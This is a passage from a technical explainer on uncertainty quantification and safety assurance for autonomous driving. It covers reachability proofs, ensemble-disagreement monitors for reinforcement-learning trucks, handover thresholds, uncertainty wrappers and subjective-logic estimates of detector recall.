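The model helped most where the network performed worst, such as on an overcast midday, when network B on its own missed almost every violation. But in clear weather at 11:45, the model still missed one violation in five. Asaadi and colleagues report these rates without the number of violations used to calculate them. If a detection rate of 100% came from 30 independent violations, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

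Unless another rule intervened, the design could also let the aircraft continue when the model's output gives no information about the aircraft's position. For inputs unlike its training data, the model assigns equal probability to all nine intervals, which is meant to express ignorance. Seven of the nine lie within the limit, so the probability of being outside it is only 22%, below the 30% threshold.

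### Planning for the worst error

An engineer can ask whether the aircraft stays on the runway under the worst errors within a given limit, instead of calculating a probability. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, did this for a similar aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. They measured the network's errors on simulated images and set limits that contained a chosen share of them. They then calculated every state from which some sequence of errors within those limits could push the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline within 20 seconds.

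The original controller was safe from its starting position when the error limits covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. It was unsafe when they covered 99.7%, though other controller settings remained safe. The result depends on the rarest errors in the test data, which are the hardest to measure. If the camera supplied ten independent images a second and 0.32% of errors fell outside the limits, there would be a 47% chance of at least one such error in 20 seconds. One such error might not cause an accident, but the proof would no longer cover that run.

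This approach also finds dangers that random sampling misses. In a test with a simulated rover, the researchers ran 10,000 random trajectories from each starting state and still missed many states from which the worst sequence of errors led to a collision. Such a sequence may be extremely improbable if the errors are independent, but it is more plausible if something persistent, such as glare, pushes every estimate in the same direction.

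The result for the same kind of aircraft can also change with the requirement. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox that checks networks by sampling, tested a taxiing aircraft that steered from noisy camera images and started 5 metres from the centreline. It did not meet the requirement of a 90% probability of being within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres.

### What a simulator cannot settle

The Oxford and KBR results all come from simulators. For the aircraft, the camera images were screen captures from a commercial flight simulator. More runs reduce the sampling error in the simulated results but don't show how dirt on a real lens would affect the controller. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a statistical limit on how far a simulated system's motion can differ from the real one. If a simulated car keeps 0.8 metres from the road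 edge and the limit is 0.3 metres, at least 0.5 metres should remain in reality, at the stated confidence level. A controller that uses camera images would also need a limit on how differently it reacts to real and simulated images, which is much harder to obtain.

Calibration depends just as much on the scenes used. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives an example from real traffic recordings, using a simple forecast that assumes constant speed and heading. When vehicles drove straight, 90% of the forecasts were within 20.2 metres of the final position, compared with 29.7 metres when they turned. An error bound calibrated for 90% coverage on straight driving would therefore cover less than 90% of turns.

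*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) uses a test that restages familiar hazards with different objects and layouts. A model's performance should drop if it has memorised the original scenes rather than learned to handle the hazards. The test works well for this kind of novelty, but only for hazards that its designers thought to include.

### End-to-end models in 2025 and 2026

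Many current end-to-end models plan a short trajectory instead of a single steering angle. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that generates many trajectories for the same scene, each with eight points 250 milliseconds apart. It measures uncertainty as the variance of the speeds that these trajectories imply. If half of them imply 8 m/s and the other half 2 m/s, the average is 5 m/s with a standard deviation of 3 m/s. As with the obstacle that a car could pass on either side, the average may suit neither plan.

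Such measures can now identify difficult situations quite well in simulation. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives by dropout uncertainty. In the least uncertain tenth, 1.01% of drives ended in a collision, off the road or short of the destination, compared with 14.96% in the most uncertain tenth. The researchers then converted uncertainty into a predicted probability of failure and tested it on 10,000 new maps, where the expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed rates) was 0.014.

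The calibration error of 1.4 percentage points is small enough for comparing drives, but it is larger than the entire failure rate of the safest group. Estimates with that much error cannot support a safety case that needs to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. A model could also achieve a low calibration error without telling drives apart, by assigning every drive the overall average failure rate. The sorting of drives by uncertainty is therefore stronger evidence than the calibration error.

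Camera-based models seem to be worse calibrated. *SUPER-AD* (2025) reports high calibration errors in existing end-to-end planners, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates can be poorly calibrated when conditions change. The survey also explains why good results on recorded drives may not carry over to driving. A small error moves the car to a position that no recording contains, where the next error may be larger. Other road users in a recording also do not react to the car.

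Average scores can hide such failures on the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores planned trajectories in recorded scenes. *DriveSafer* (2026) added map information and safety-related training to an existing planner. The average score rose by only 2.2 points, to 90.3 out of 100, but the number of scenes that scored zero, the worst failures, fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146, or from 5.4% to 2.8%. The remaining failures were no easier to predict. In the newer version of the benchmark, the harder test multiplies the score for each real scene by the average score in simulated follow-up scenes (*Seeing Is Not Steering*, 2026).

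Averaging uncertainty over a run can also hide brief dangers, as *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) points out for robots that handle objects. If uncertainty is 0.1 for 95 readings and 0.9 for five, the average is 0.14, which is lower than the average for a harmless run with a constant 0.2. Grewal and colleagues avoided this problem by using the highest value in each short window.

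### Cars that follow spoken instructions

Vision-language-action models combine camera images with text to produce driving outputs. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the output can be a trajectory, a control signal, a general manoeuvre or a description in words. The language part adds broad knowledge that may help in rare situations. It also adds a new source of error, because a model may assign high confidence to an answer that is common in text but has no support in the image. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore uses an uncertainty score that also measures how much the relevant parts of the image contribute to the answer.

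Passengers' instructions create a further hazard, since "overtake now" may be safe on one road and deadly on another. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* offers two reusable templates, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it carries out safe ones. Both are necessary because a car that refused every instruction would still satisfy the first. The researchers used the templates to build a safety case for SimLingo, a camera-based model that drives in CARLA. The safety case uses nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

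The templates require engineers to label each instruction as safe or dangerous in a given situation, but many instructions won't fit clearly into either category. The researchers leave the handling of uncertainty to future work. If the model gives a 90% probability that the oncoming lane is clear, a safety case needs a rule for whether "overtake now" counts as safe. It also needs test results. If each of the nine situations needs its own evidence, then by the rule of three, supporting a limit of one accepted dangerous instruction in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent trials per situation, or 27,000 in total, with no dangerous instruction accepted.

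## A reinforcement-learning driver that hands over when it is unsure

The steering networks in the Oxford study learned by imitating recorded driving. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that its designers define. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, trained an agent to drive a simulated truck on a motorway. It earned more reward the faster it drove and lost 10 points for a collision. Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards:

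return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and the best actions after that. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

Such an agent outputs an action in every state, even one it has never met, because one of the estimates is always the highest. If the network gives 7.1 for braking, 7.4 for keeping speed and 6.9 for changing lane, the agent keeps its speed, whether those numbers are based on thousands of similar situations or none. An agent trained only on one-way roads would still choose an action this way with a car coming towards it.

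### Counting votes in a grid world

One remedy, as with the steering networks, is to train several agents and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) examined how such a warning could support a safety argument. In its deliberately simple task, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10-by-10 grid and must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps with ten randomly placed obstacles. For the test, they arranged familiar obstacles in a line and added one of a kind the agents had never seen.

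In each square, every agent votes for an action. The monitor counts the votes for each action and calculates the variance of the four counts. A low variance means the agents disagree. With ten agents, the variance is 18.75 if they all vote "up" and 6.25 if they split evenly between "up" and "right".

But agents also disagree when two actions are equally good. On a diagonal path to the goal, for example, going up first is as short as going right first. The researchers therefore replaced the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one, counted the votes again and looked at the difference between the two counts. The table illustrates this comparison with invented votes from ten agents.

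| Agent's position | Votes with unfamiliar obstacle | Votes with familiar obstacle | Difference in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the diagonal, far from the obstacle | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Beside the obstacle | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 12.5 |

Unlike the first count, the difference can distinguish these positions. Eilers and colleagues then compared the two monitors over all positions of the agent and the unfamiliar obstacle, with thresholds tuned to give similar false-alarm rates.

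| Monitor | Probability of a missed hazard | Probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | 0 |
| Variance of votes | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Difference from the familiar case | 0.25% | 11.2% |

The simple monitor removed 91% of the hazards and the improved one removed 94%. By these figures, the improved monitor reduced hazards by a factor of 17 compared with no monitor and 1.6 compared with the simple one. The factors in the paper's text are a little higher, at 20 and 1.75.

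The calculation assumes that an agent always avoids the obstacle once the monitor raises an alarm. The improved monitor also works only if the unfamiliar object has been identified, so that a familiar one can be substituted. The researchers could identify the object because they had placed it themselves. On a road, identifying it would be most of the problem. The researchers leave the choice of a suitable familiar scene to future work.

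### Technical and assurance uncertainty

Eilers and colleagues use "technical uncertainty" to mean unpredictability in how a component performs, such as how an agent reacts to an obstacle it has never seen. "Assurance uncertainty" is a lack of confidence in the claims about the component, because the evidence or reasoning may be weak. They also name specification uncertainty, which concerns whether anyone has defined safe behaviour properly.

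The researchers illustrate the monitor with a hypothetical acceptance criterion of fewer than three missed hazards per 1,000. The simple monitor misses 3.9 and fails, while the improved one misses 2.5 and passes. Beyond this technical test, assurance depends on possible defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might not hold, such as tests that omit rare cases. One approach they cite, Baconian probability, measures confidence in an argument by how many of its identified defeaters have been eliminated.

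Counting defeaters has a weakness, since a careless author who identifies only a few can eliminate them all. But the count does show that the second, improved monitor dealt with the doubt about equally good routes and introduced a new one about whether a suitable familiar scene will be available. Although the measured hazard rate fell by more than a third, confidence in the claim for a real vehicle may not have risen.

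### A truck that brakes when its networks disagree

Hoel and colleagues, from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, tested the same principle in simulated traffic. Their 16-metre truck drove on a three-lane, one-way motorway among 25 cars travelling at 15 to 35 m/s. An ensemble of ten networks estimated the return for each of ten possible actions. Each network learned from a different random selection of the truck's experience, and its estimate had two parts:

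Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a)

Training adjusts f_k but not p_k, a random network weighted by β. In familiar states, f_k has learned to compensate for p_k, so the ten estimates agree. They spread apart in unfamiliar states, where f_k has not learned to do this.

Disagreement here is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean. In ordinary test traffic it settled at about 0.01 for the chosen action, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.02. The truck takes the best action whose disagreement is below the threshold, and brakes at 4 m/s² if no action qualifies. Disagreement exceeded 0.2 with oncoming vehicles, which the training never included.

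In one test, the truck approached a stationary vehicle at 25 m/s while slower traffic blocked the next lane. A plain DQN agent braked too late and crashed. Acting on the ensemble's average estimate would also have kept the truck at speed and caused a crash. But disagreement within the ensemble passed the threshold as soon as the stationary vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck stopped in time.

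In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s while a slow vehicle ahead gave the truck a reason to overtake. The DQN agent changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble's disagreement about changing lanes was just above 0.025, which exceeded the threshold, so the truck stayed in its lane until the car had passed. With a threshold of 0.03, it might have pulled out. Each of these tests covers a single situation, so they don't establish a failure rate.

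### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold catches more failures but causes more unnecessary handovers. The same three researchers measured this trade-off a year later in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), with a truck crossing a busy junction where obstacles hid some of the traffic. The agent estimated the full distribution of possible returns, and the truck fell back on stopping if the spread was too wide. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, since it comes from hidden cars and from not knowing where visible ones will turn.

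| Largest spread allowed | Collisions | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| 4 | 0.9% | 33.5 s |
| 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |

Lowering the limit to 3 removed about 70% of the collisions and added less than two seconds. Lowering it from 2 to 1 removed the last 0.2 percentage points and added 22 seconds. By the rule of three, the 1,000 crossings without a collision in the last row are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 0.3%. The other cars in the simulation ignored the truck, which made collisions more frequent than they would be on a road.

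A separate test raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 m/s, the maximum in training, to 25 m/s. Without a limit on disagreement between the networks, collisions rose sharply. A strict limit kept them near zero, but more trucks failed to cross within the time allowed.

Needless handovers can also be dangerous, for instance if hard braking surprises the driver behind. The next table uses invented figures: of 100,000 decisions, 100 would be failures, and one handover in 1,000 causes an accident.

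| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms among good decisions | Failures missed | Accidents from handovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 20% | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 40 | 1 | 41 |

A less cautious setting is safer here than the most cautious one. Even with the medium threshold, fewer than 2% of the alarms are real, because good decisions greatly outnumber bad ones. Similarly, *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* measured a 15% failure rate in the most uncertain tenth of its simulated drives, so handing over in all of them would have interrupted 85% needlessly.

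A designer can also set the threshold from a tolerated miss rate. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for an agent that controls a power grid. The method identifies the critical states in data kept back from training and sets the threshold so that only the tolerated share of them scores below it. With 200 critical states and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the threshold would lie just above the ten lowest scores. The rate then holds for states similar to those 200.

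Some designs avoid sudden interventions by replacing the sharp switch with continuous adjustment. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses an ensemble's epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to adjust the slack in a driving controller's safety constraints. This makes the monitor harder to test, because there is no single alarm to count as right or wrong.

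### When braking is not enough

The newest comparison, *AutoAgent0* (2026), gives reason for caution about the whole approach. It tested several safety mechanisms around SparseDriveV2, an end-to-end planner that proposes trajectories from camera images. One mechanism slowed the car when the scores of the candidate trajectories showed too much uncertainty. The tests used 80 pairs of simulated routes, each pair with a familiar and an unfamiliar version, and the car drove each route once.

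| System | Success, familiar routes | Success, unfamiliar routes | Driving score, familiar routes | Driving score, unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 75.0% | 52.5% | 70.3 | 63.1 |
| With uncertainty monitor | 60.0% | 32.5% | 74.5 | 60.7 |
| With AutoAgent0 | 82.5% | 85.0% | 79.8 | 81.6 |

The monitor lowered the overall success rate from 63.8% to 46.3%. A car that brakes and never gets going again counts as unsuccessful, so the drop does not mean that the car crashed more often. But the driving score, which also reflects infractions, rose only on familiar routes and fell on unfamiliar ones, where the monitor should have been most useful.

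*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports a milder version of this problem. The car braked when the speeds of its candidate trajectories varied too much. On one benchmark, collisions with vehicles fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but more runs timed out and the overall score did not improve.

AutoAgent0 relies less on the planner's own uncertainty. A separate detector builds a picture of the scene, fixed rules check each proposed trajectory against it, and a vision-language model selects a recovery manoeuvre if no proposal passes. In a test of the separate parts, the rules alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. Better scene information reduced collisions to 0.050 and raised success to 74.0%. Adding recovery manoeuvres raised success to 83.4%, but collisions rose again to 0.145,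 because a car that drives round a blockage takes more risks than one that waits behind it. Anyone writing a safety case would have to state whether fewer collisions or a higher success rate matters more.

### How much a 90% monitor is worth

A monitor that catches 90% of failures cuts a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 decisions to 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example. But the 90% is an estimate. If it comes from a test in which the monitor caught 18 of 20 independent failures, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% lower bound of about 72%. The monitor may therefore miss up to about 28% of failures, so the safety case can support a failure rate no lower than about 2.8 per 10,000 decisions.

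Testing the monitor on more failures narrows the gap. If it catches 180 of 200, the lower bound is about 86% and the claim improves to 1.4 per 10,000, even though neither the car nor the monitor has changed. But at one failure per 1,000 decisions, collecting 200 failures takes about 200,000 decisions, compared with 20,000 for the smaller test.

The figure of 2.8 also assumes the component's failure rate is known exactly. Engineers can avoid this by counting missed failures directly. Two misses in 20,000 independent decisions give a 95% upper bound of 3.1 per 10,000, which accounts for uncertainty about both the component and the monitor.

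### Error estimates for an existing model

An ensemble requires training several networks, whereas an uncertainty wrapper leaves the existing model unchanged and estimates from outside how likely its output is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the three sources of error that the wrapper covers: the model may fit imperfectly even under good conditions, the input may be poor, or the vehicle may be outside the scope for which engineers built the model.

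To account for input quality, the wrapper uses a decision tree that divides the conditions of use by factors such as rain and darkness. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) explains that each leaf of the tree covers conditions with similar uncertainty. Engineers run the model on labelled data, count the errors in each leaf and calculate an upper bound on the leaf's error rate at a chosen confidence level.

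Suppose a traffic-sign classifier makes no errors on 3,000 signs in dry daylight and eight errors on 200 signs in rain at dusk. Its overall error rate is 0.25%, but the upper bound on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is 0.1% in dry daylight and 7.1% in rain at dusk. The wrapper reports the bound for the current conditions, so the car can slow down in rain at dusk without also slowing down in dry daylight.

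A separate scope model checks, for example, whether the GPS position is within the permitted region. If it gives a 1% probability that the car is out of scope, and the wrapper counts every out-of-scope output as wrong, the second bound rises to about 8%.

The estimate can change abruptly at the boundary between two leaves. If the tree splits at 3 mm of rain per hour, a change from 2.9 to 3.1 can raise the estimate from 0.1% to 7.1%. The 2022 study set out to reduce these jumps. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the method to successive measurements, such as repeated images of one sign. The combined estimate has to account for errors that persist from image to image, as with neighbouring video frames.

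Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, link confidence more directly to the operating domain. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving. Starting from that hazard, they use fault trees (diagrams of how causes combine) to identify conditions that could make the object detector fail, such as fog, poor light and speed. These conditions become nodes in a Bayesian network, along with the completeness of the training data, the adequacy of the tests and the detector's uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout.

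During driving, sensors report the current conditions and the network recalculates its confidence. In an invented example, a detector works 99% of the time in clear air and 80% of the time in dense fog, and fog is present 5% of the time. Confidence is 98% before the car measures visibility and falls to 80% if the car detects fog. Unlike a wrapper's bounds, the initial probabilities come from experts, though simulation or operating data can refine them.

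In this proof of concept, software learned the limits of the operating domain from simulated drives, and the paper's example shows why someone should review them. For the same light and fog, one rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain stays below a certain level.

### What the assurance case must show for the monitor

A monitor supports a safety case only if it triggers on dangerous errors. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a supervisor for a vision-language-action model, but the supervisor's switching conditions were never met during the benchmark. Its measured effect came entirely from permanent limits on steering and throttle, so the benchmark is no evidence that the switching works. An alarm can also fire without effect, as in some *AutoAgent0* runs where the warning was too brief to trigger an intervention.

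The monitor must also be able to detect what the component misses. The ten networks in the Volvo truck receive only the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. These inputs do not include patches of ice or pedestrians, so the networks would agree with one another and could all be wrong. The out-of-distribution detector proposed for the tyre-noise classifier had the same weakness. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reviews monitors that check other things, such as whether the planned path would collide with another road user's predicted path and whether the scene obeys written driving rules.

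A monitor that is independent of the component is still inadequate if it checks the wrong property. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) put a safety shield around a trained DQN motorway agent. The shield limited immediate driving risk but did not detect commands that were wrong for the journey as a whole, such as one that would take the vehicle into a restricted zone.

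At 25 m/s, the truck needs 78 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², plus up to 25 metres because it makes only one decision a second. This is well within the 200-metre sensor range. A human driver who needed five seconds to take over would travel 125 metres before braking, bringing the total to 203 metres, which exceeds the sensor range.

*RoG-DAgger* (2026) shows how quickly the chances of avoiding a collision shrink. The researchers took situations from shortly before simulated collisions and asked an expert driving program for a plan. Within the last 20 frames, 43.2% of its plans would still have led to a collision, compared with 29.6% over the last 40 frames. The researchers attribute these failures partly to late intervention and partly to the expert's limited range of manoeuvres.

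Shafaei, Kugele and colleagues (2018) made an early proposal for such monitors in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, but assumed that engineers know the safe fallback action beforehand. The theory in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes that a feasible fallback exists, and the paper warns that a shield can create unjustified confidence in an untested agent.

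When the agent in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* was uncertain, the truck stopped only if it could do so before the junction, because stopping later would have left it in the path of crossing traffic. Otherwise, it followed the agent's recommendation despite the uncertainty.

A learned fallback can have a similar flaw. *SEVI* (2026) switches to a learned recovery policy when the predicted risk or the epistemic uncertainty is too high. But the recovery objective uses only the predicted risk. In an unfamiliar state, the recovery policy may therefore depend on the same prediction that the monitor has just rejected.

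*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) has a stronger fallback. Its simulated car normally relies on a neural-network ensemble to predict where a pedestrian will walk. If the networks disagree too much, the car switches to a reachability-based controller, which considers where the pedestrian could go. For example, a person who moves at no more than 2 m/s must be within 4 metres of their starting position after two seconds. The safety argument for this fallback needs evidence for the assumed maximum speed and the measured starting position, but not for the ensemble's prediction.

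### Inputs that nobody can sample

Testers cannot measure how often a monitor catches unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can draw a representative sample of them. Shafaei and colleagues point out that training data are incomplete by definition, and the same applies to any collection of unfamiliar test inputs. Calibration on familiar data can show how often the monitor raises a false alarm in familiar conditions, but not how often it will miss something new.

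Testers usually leave something out of the training data on purpose, as Eilers and colleagues did with an obstacle and Hoel and colleagues did with oncoming traffic. If a monitor detects 18 of 20 omitted kinds of object, the lower bound of 72% on its detection rate applies to new kinds only if they resemble a random draw from the same pool. But a person chose the 20 kinds, and probably chose ones that were easy to think of.

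Another approach is to widen the safety margin instead of raising an alarm. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) calculates error bounds for a vehicle model that are narrow where data are dense and widen as the vehicle moves away from those data. The permitted failure probabilities add up over time, so if each of 1,000 planning cycles is allowed a 0.01% chance of failure, the guaranteed probability that none of them fails is at least 90%. The wider margin helps with novelty that can be measured as distance from the data, such as a higher speed. It would not help with the icy patch in a familiar bend unless friction were among the model's inputs.

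Engineers can also make some unfamiliar inputs familiar through further training. Hoel and colleagues suggest that guiding this training may be a more important use of uncertainty than triggering the brakes. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, half of the simulated drivers earn a reward for making their neighbours more uncertain, and the others learn to cope. The share of drives that reached the goal without a collision rose from 97.97% to 99.12% on a dataset the agents had not trained on. The agents still learn only about the traffic and road layouts that the simulator can produce.

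The most convincing reply is to rely less on detecting novelty. A restricted operating domain excludes many unexpected situations, and a check that runs on every trajectory can reject a collision course whether or not the situation has been flagged as new. Hoel and colleagues expect that a real vehicle would need such a safety layer beneath the learned agent. The assurance case can then include a measured catch rate for the kinds of novelty that engineers have tested, without relying on the monitor for any others.

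## Person and traffic-cone detectors: how much evidence stands behind a score

A planner can slow the car only for objects that a detector reports. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop, so it can stop in time for a person first reported at 60 metres but not at 25.

Waymo's driverless taxis had this kind of trouble with roadworks. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes how seven of them drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May 2026. Waymo told the regulator that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. The new software, for 3,871 vehicles, recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one.

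Engineers usually summarise a detector by its recall, the share of real objects that it finds. But a recall of 95.7% can mean that it found 22 of 23 cones or 2,334 of 2,440, and the second result is much stronger evidence. Subjective logic is a way of calculating with beliefs that accounts for the amount of evidence behind them.

### Turning hits and misses into an opinion

A subjective opinion about a claim divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the shares are

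belief = r ÷ (r + s + W)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W ÷ (r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, usually 2. It works like two imaginary observations made before the test. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability assigned to the claim without any evidence, usually 0.5. It divides up the uncertainty when someone needs a single figure:

expected value = belief + a × uncertainty

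Every opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each recall from 0 to 1 is. Its two parameters are r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. With the usual settings, these become r + 1 and s + 1, and the curve is the same one Bayes' theorem gives if every recall was equally plausible before the test.

The larger cone test comes from *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, which studies a function that helps a car drive through motorway construction sites. The table compares this test with the invented smaller test and with no test.

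| Cones found | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 22 of 23 | 0.880 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.920 | 79% to 99% |
| 2,334 of 2,440 | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.0008 | 0.956 | 94.8% to 96.4% |

The uncertainty depends only on the number of observations. A detector that missed 2,334 of the 2,440 cones would have the same uncertainty of 0.0008, so a low value means only that the test was large.

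The belief of 0.956 estimates how often the detector finds a cone, not how likely the detector is to be good enough. Under the Beta distribution, the probability that the detector has a recall of at least 95% is 93%, but the probability that it has a recall of at least 96% is only about 18%. An assurance case therefore has to state the required recall before it can turn these counts into confidence in a claim.

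The 0.0008 covers only the randomness of drawing 2,440 cones. The researchers did not know how good the dataset was, so they added uncertainty to the opinion by hand before using it in their argument.

### How a recall of 98% shrinks

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) tried to calculate such additions. They trained a neural network on German traffic signs and looked at one class, the construction sign, which should make a motorway autopilot hand control back to the driver. The network recognised 470 of 480 test images, a recall of 98%.

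The counts give a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. Herd and Burton report a 95% interval from 95.6% to 99.1% and suggest using the lower end as a cautious estimate. Those limits match a 99% interval for these counts. The 95% interval runs from about 96.2% to 98.9%, so allowing for sample size lowers the cautious estimate slightly less than they report.

Their next step discounts the result for poor calibration, using a rule for second-hand information. If A holds an opinion and B trusts A only partly, B's opinion is

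belief = trust × A's belief

disbelief = trust × A's disbelief

uncertainty = 1 − trust × (A's belief + A's disbelief)

Here A's opinion is the recall result. The trust comes from the network's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The score was 0.004, which is good. The discounted opinion has an uncertainty of 0.01, and the cautious estimate falls to 94%.

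A test on about 200 signs would give an uncertainty of 0.01, so the discount for a small calibration error has removed more than half of the evidence. This discount is doubtful because the researchers counted hits and misses against known labels, and poor calibration doesn't change those counts. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications, but any that occurred in the test are already among the ten misses. They acknowledge that someone still has to check how well the discounted distributions reflect the actual statistical uncertainty.

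Discounting for gaps in the test data is easier to justify, because a test provides little evidence about conditions it left out. Herd and Burton assumed several values for coverage of the operating domain rather than measuring it. The lower limit on recall was 91% if the tests covered 99% of the combinations of conditions, and 70% if they covered 90%. This calculation treats all combinations alike. If the missing tenth consists of conditions that rarely occur together, 70% is far too pessimistic, but if it includes ordinary rain at night, the average may hide a serious weakness.

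### A person detector in clear weather and in fog

*CUBICS*, which tracks the evidence for each situation separately, replaces the assumed discount with counts. Herd and colleagues applied it to YOLOv12, a recent object detector, trained on a large collection of American driving images. The 10,000 validation images have labels for weather and time of day and show 24,650 people.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
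|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The pooled recall has almost no uncertainty and describes clear days well, but in fog at dawn or dusk the detector missed 17 of 22 people. Those 22 are less than 0.1% of the total, so finding all of them would have raised the pooled recall by less than 0.1 percentage points. Adding more images in the same proportions would make the pooled recall more precise, but it still would not reveal the detector's poor performance in these conditions.

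The fog result is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 44%. This interval treats the 22 people as independent trials. They may come from only a few images, in which case the true interval is wider.

### The same average with 21 times the uncertainty

The researchers also combined the separate opinions into one overall figure, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. The expected recall was again 0.653, but the uncertainty was 0.00174 instead of 0.000081, about 21 times as much.

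The average recall stays the same because the weights come from the same images. Suppose a test set contains 900 people in clear weather, of whom the detector finds 630, and 100 in fog, of whom it finds 20. Pooling gives 650 of 1,000, or 65%. Weighting the separate recalls by each condition's share of the people gives 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20%, which is also 65%.

The uncertainty grows because each situation's estimate uses only the data from that situation. In the example, the uncertainty is 0.0022 for clear weather and 0.0196 for fog. The weighted average is 0.0040, twice the pooled value of 0.0020. Herd and colleagues add a further amount because the data don't fully determine how often each situation occurs.

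Part of the factor of 21 comes from how the uncertainty is calculated. Each situation starts with its own two imaginary observations, so in a plain weighted average, dividing the data into k situations multiplies the uncertainty by about k. Dividing the same images more finely would have produced a larger factor without adding any information about the detector. The factor for cars, trucks and bicycles ranged from 15 to 25.

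The combined uncertainty is also still small. A pooled test on about 1,150 people would give the same uncertainty, with a 95% interval for recall of roughly 63% to 68%. Someone who saw only the combined figure would have no reason to suspect that recall in fog is 25%. If fog at dawn or dusk made up 5% of encounters, overall recall would fall only to about 63%, but the detector would miss three in four people in those conditions. The separate opinions are therefore more useful to a safety argument than the combined one.

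### Where to collect data and where to restrict use

In the separate opinions, low recall with low uncertainty suggests that the model is weak and needs improvement, while adequate recall with high uncertainty suggests that engineers need more tests in that situation because they have too little evidence. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as an example of the second case and suggest either restricting use in those conditions or collecting data first.

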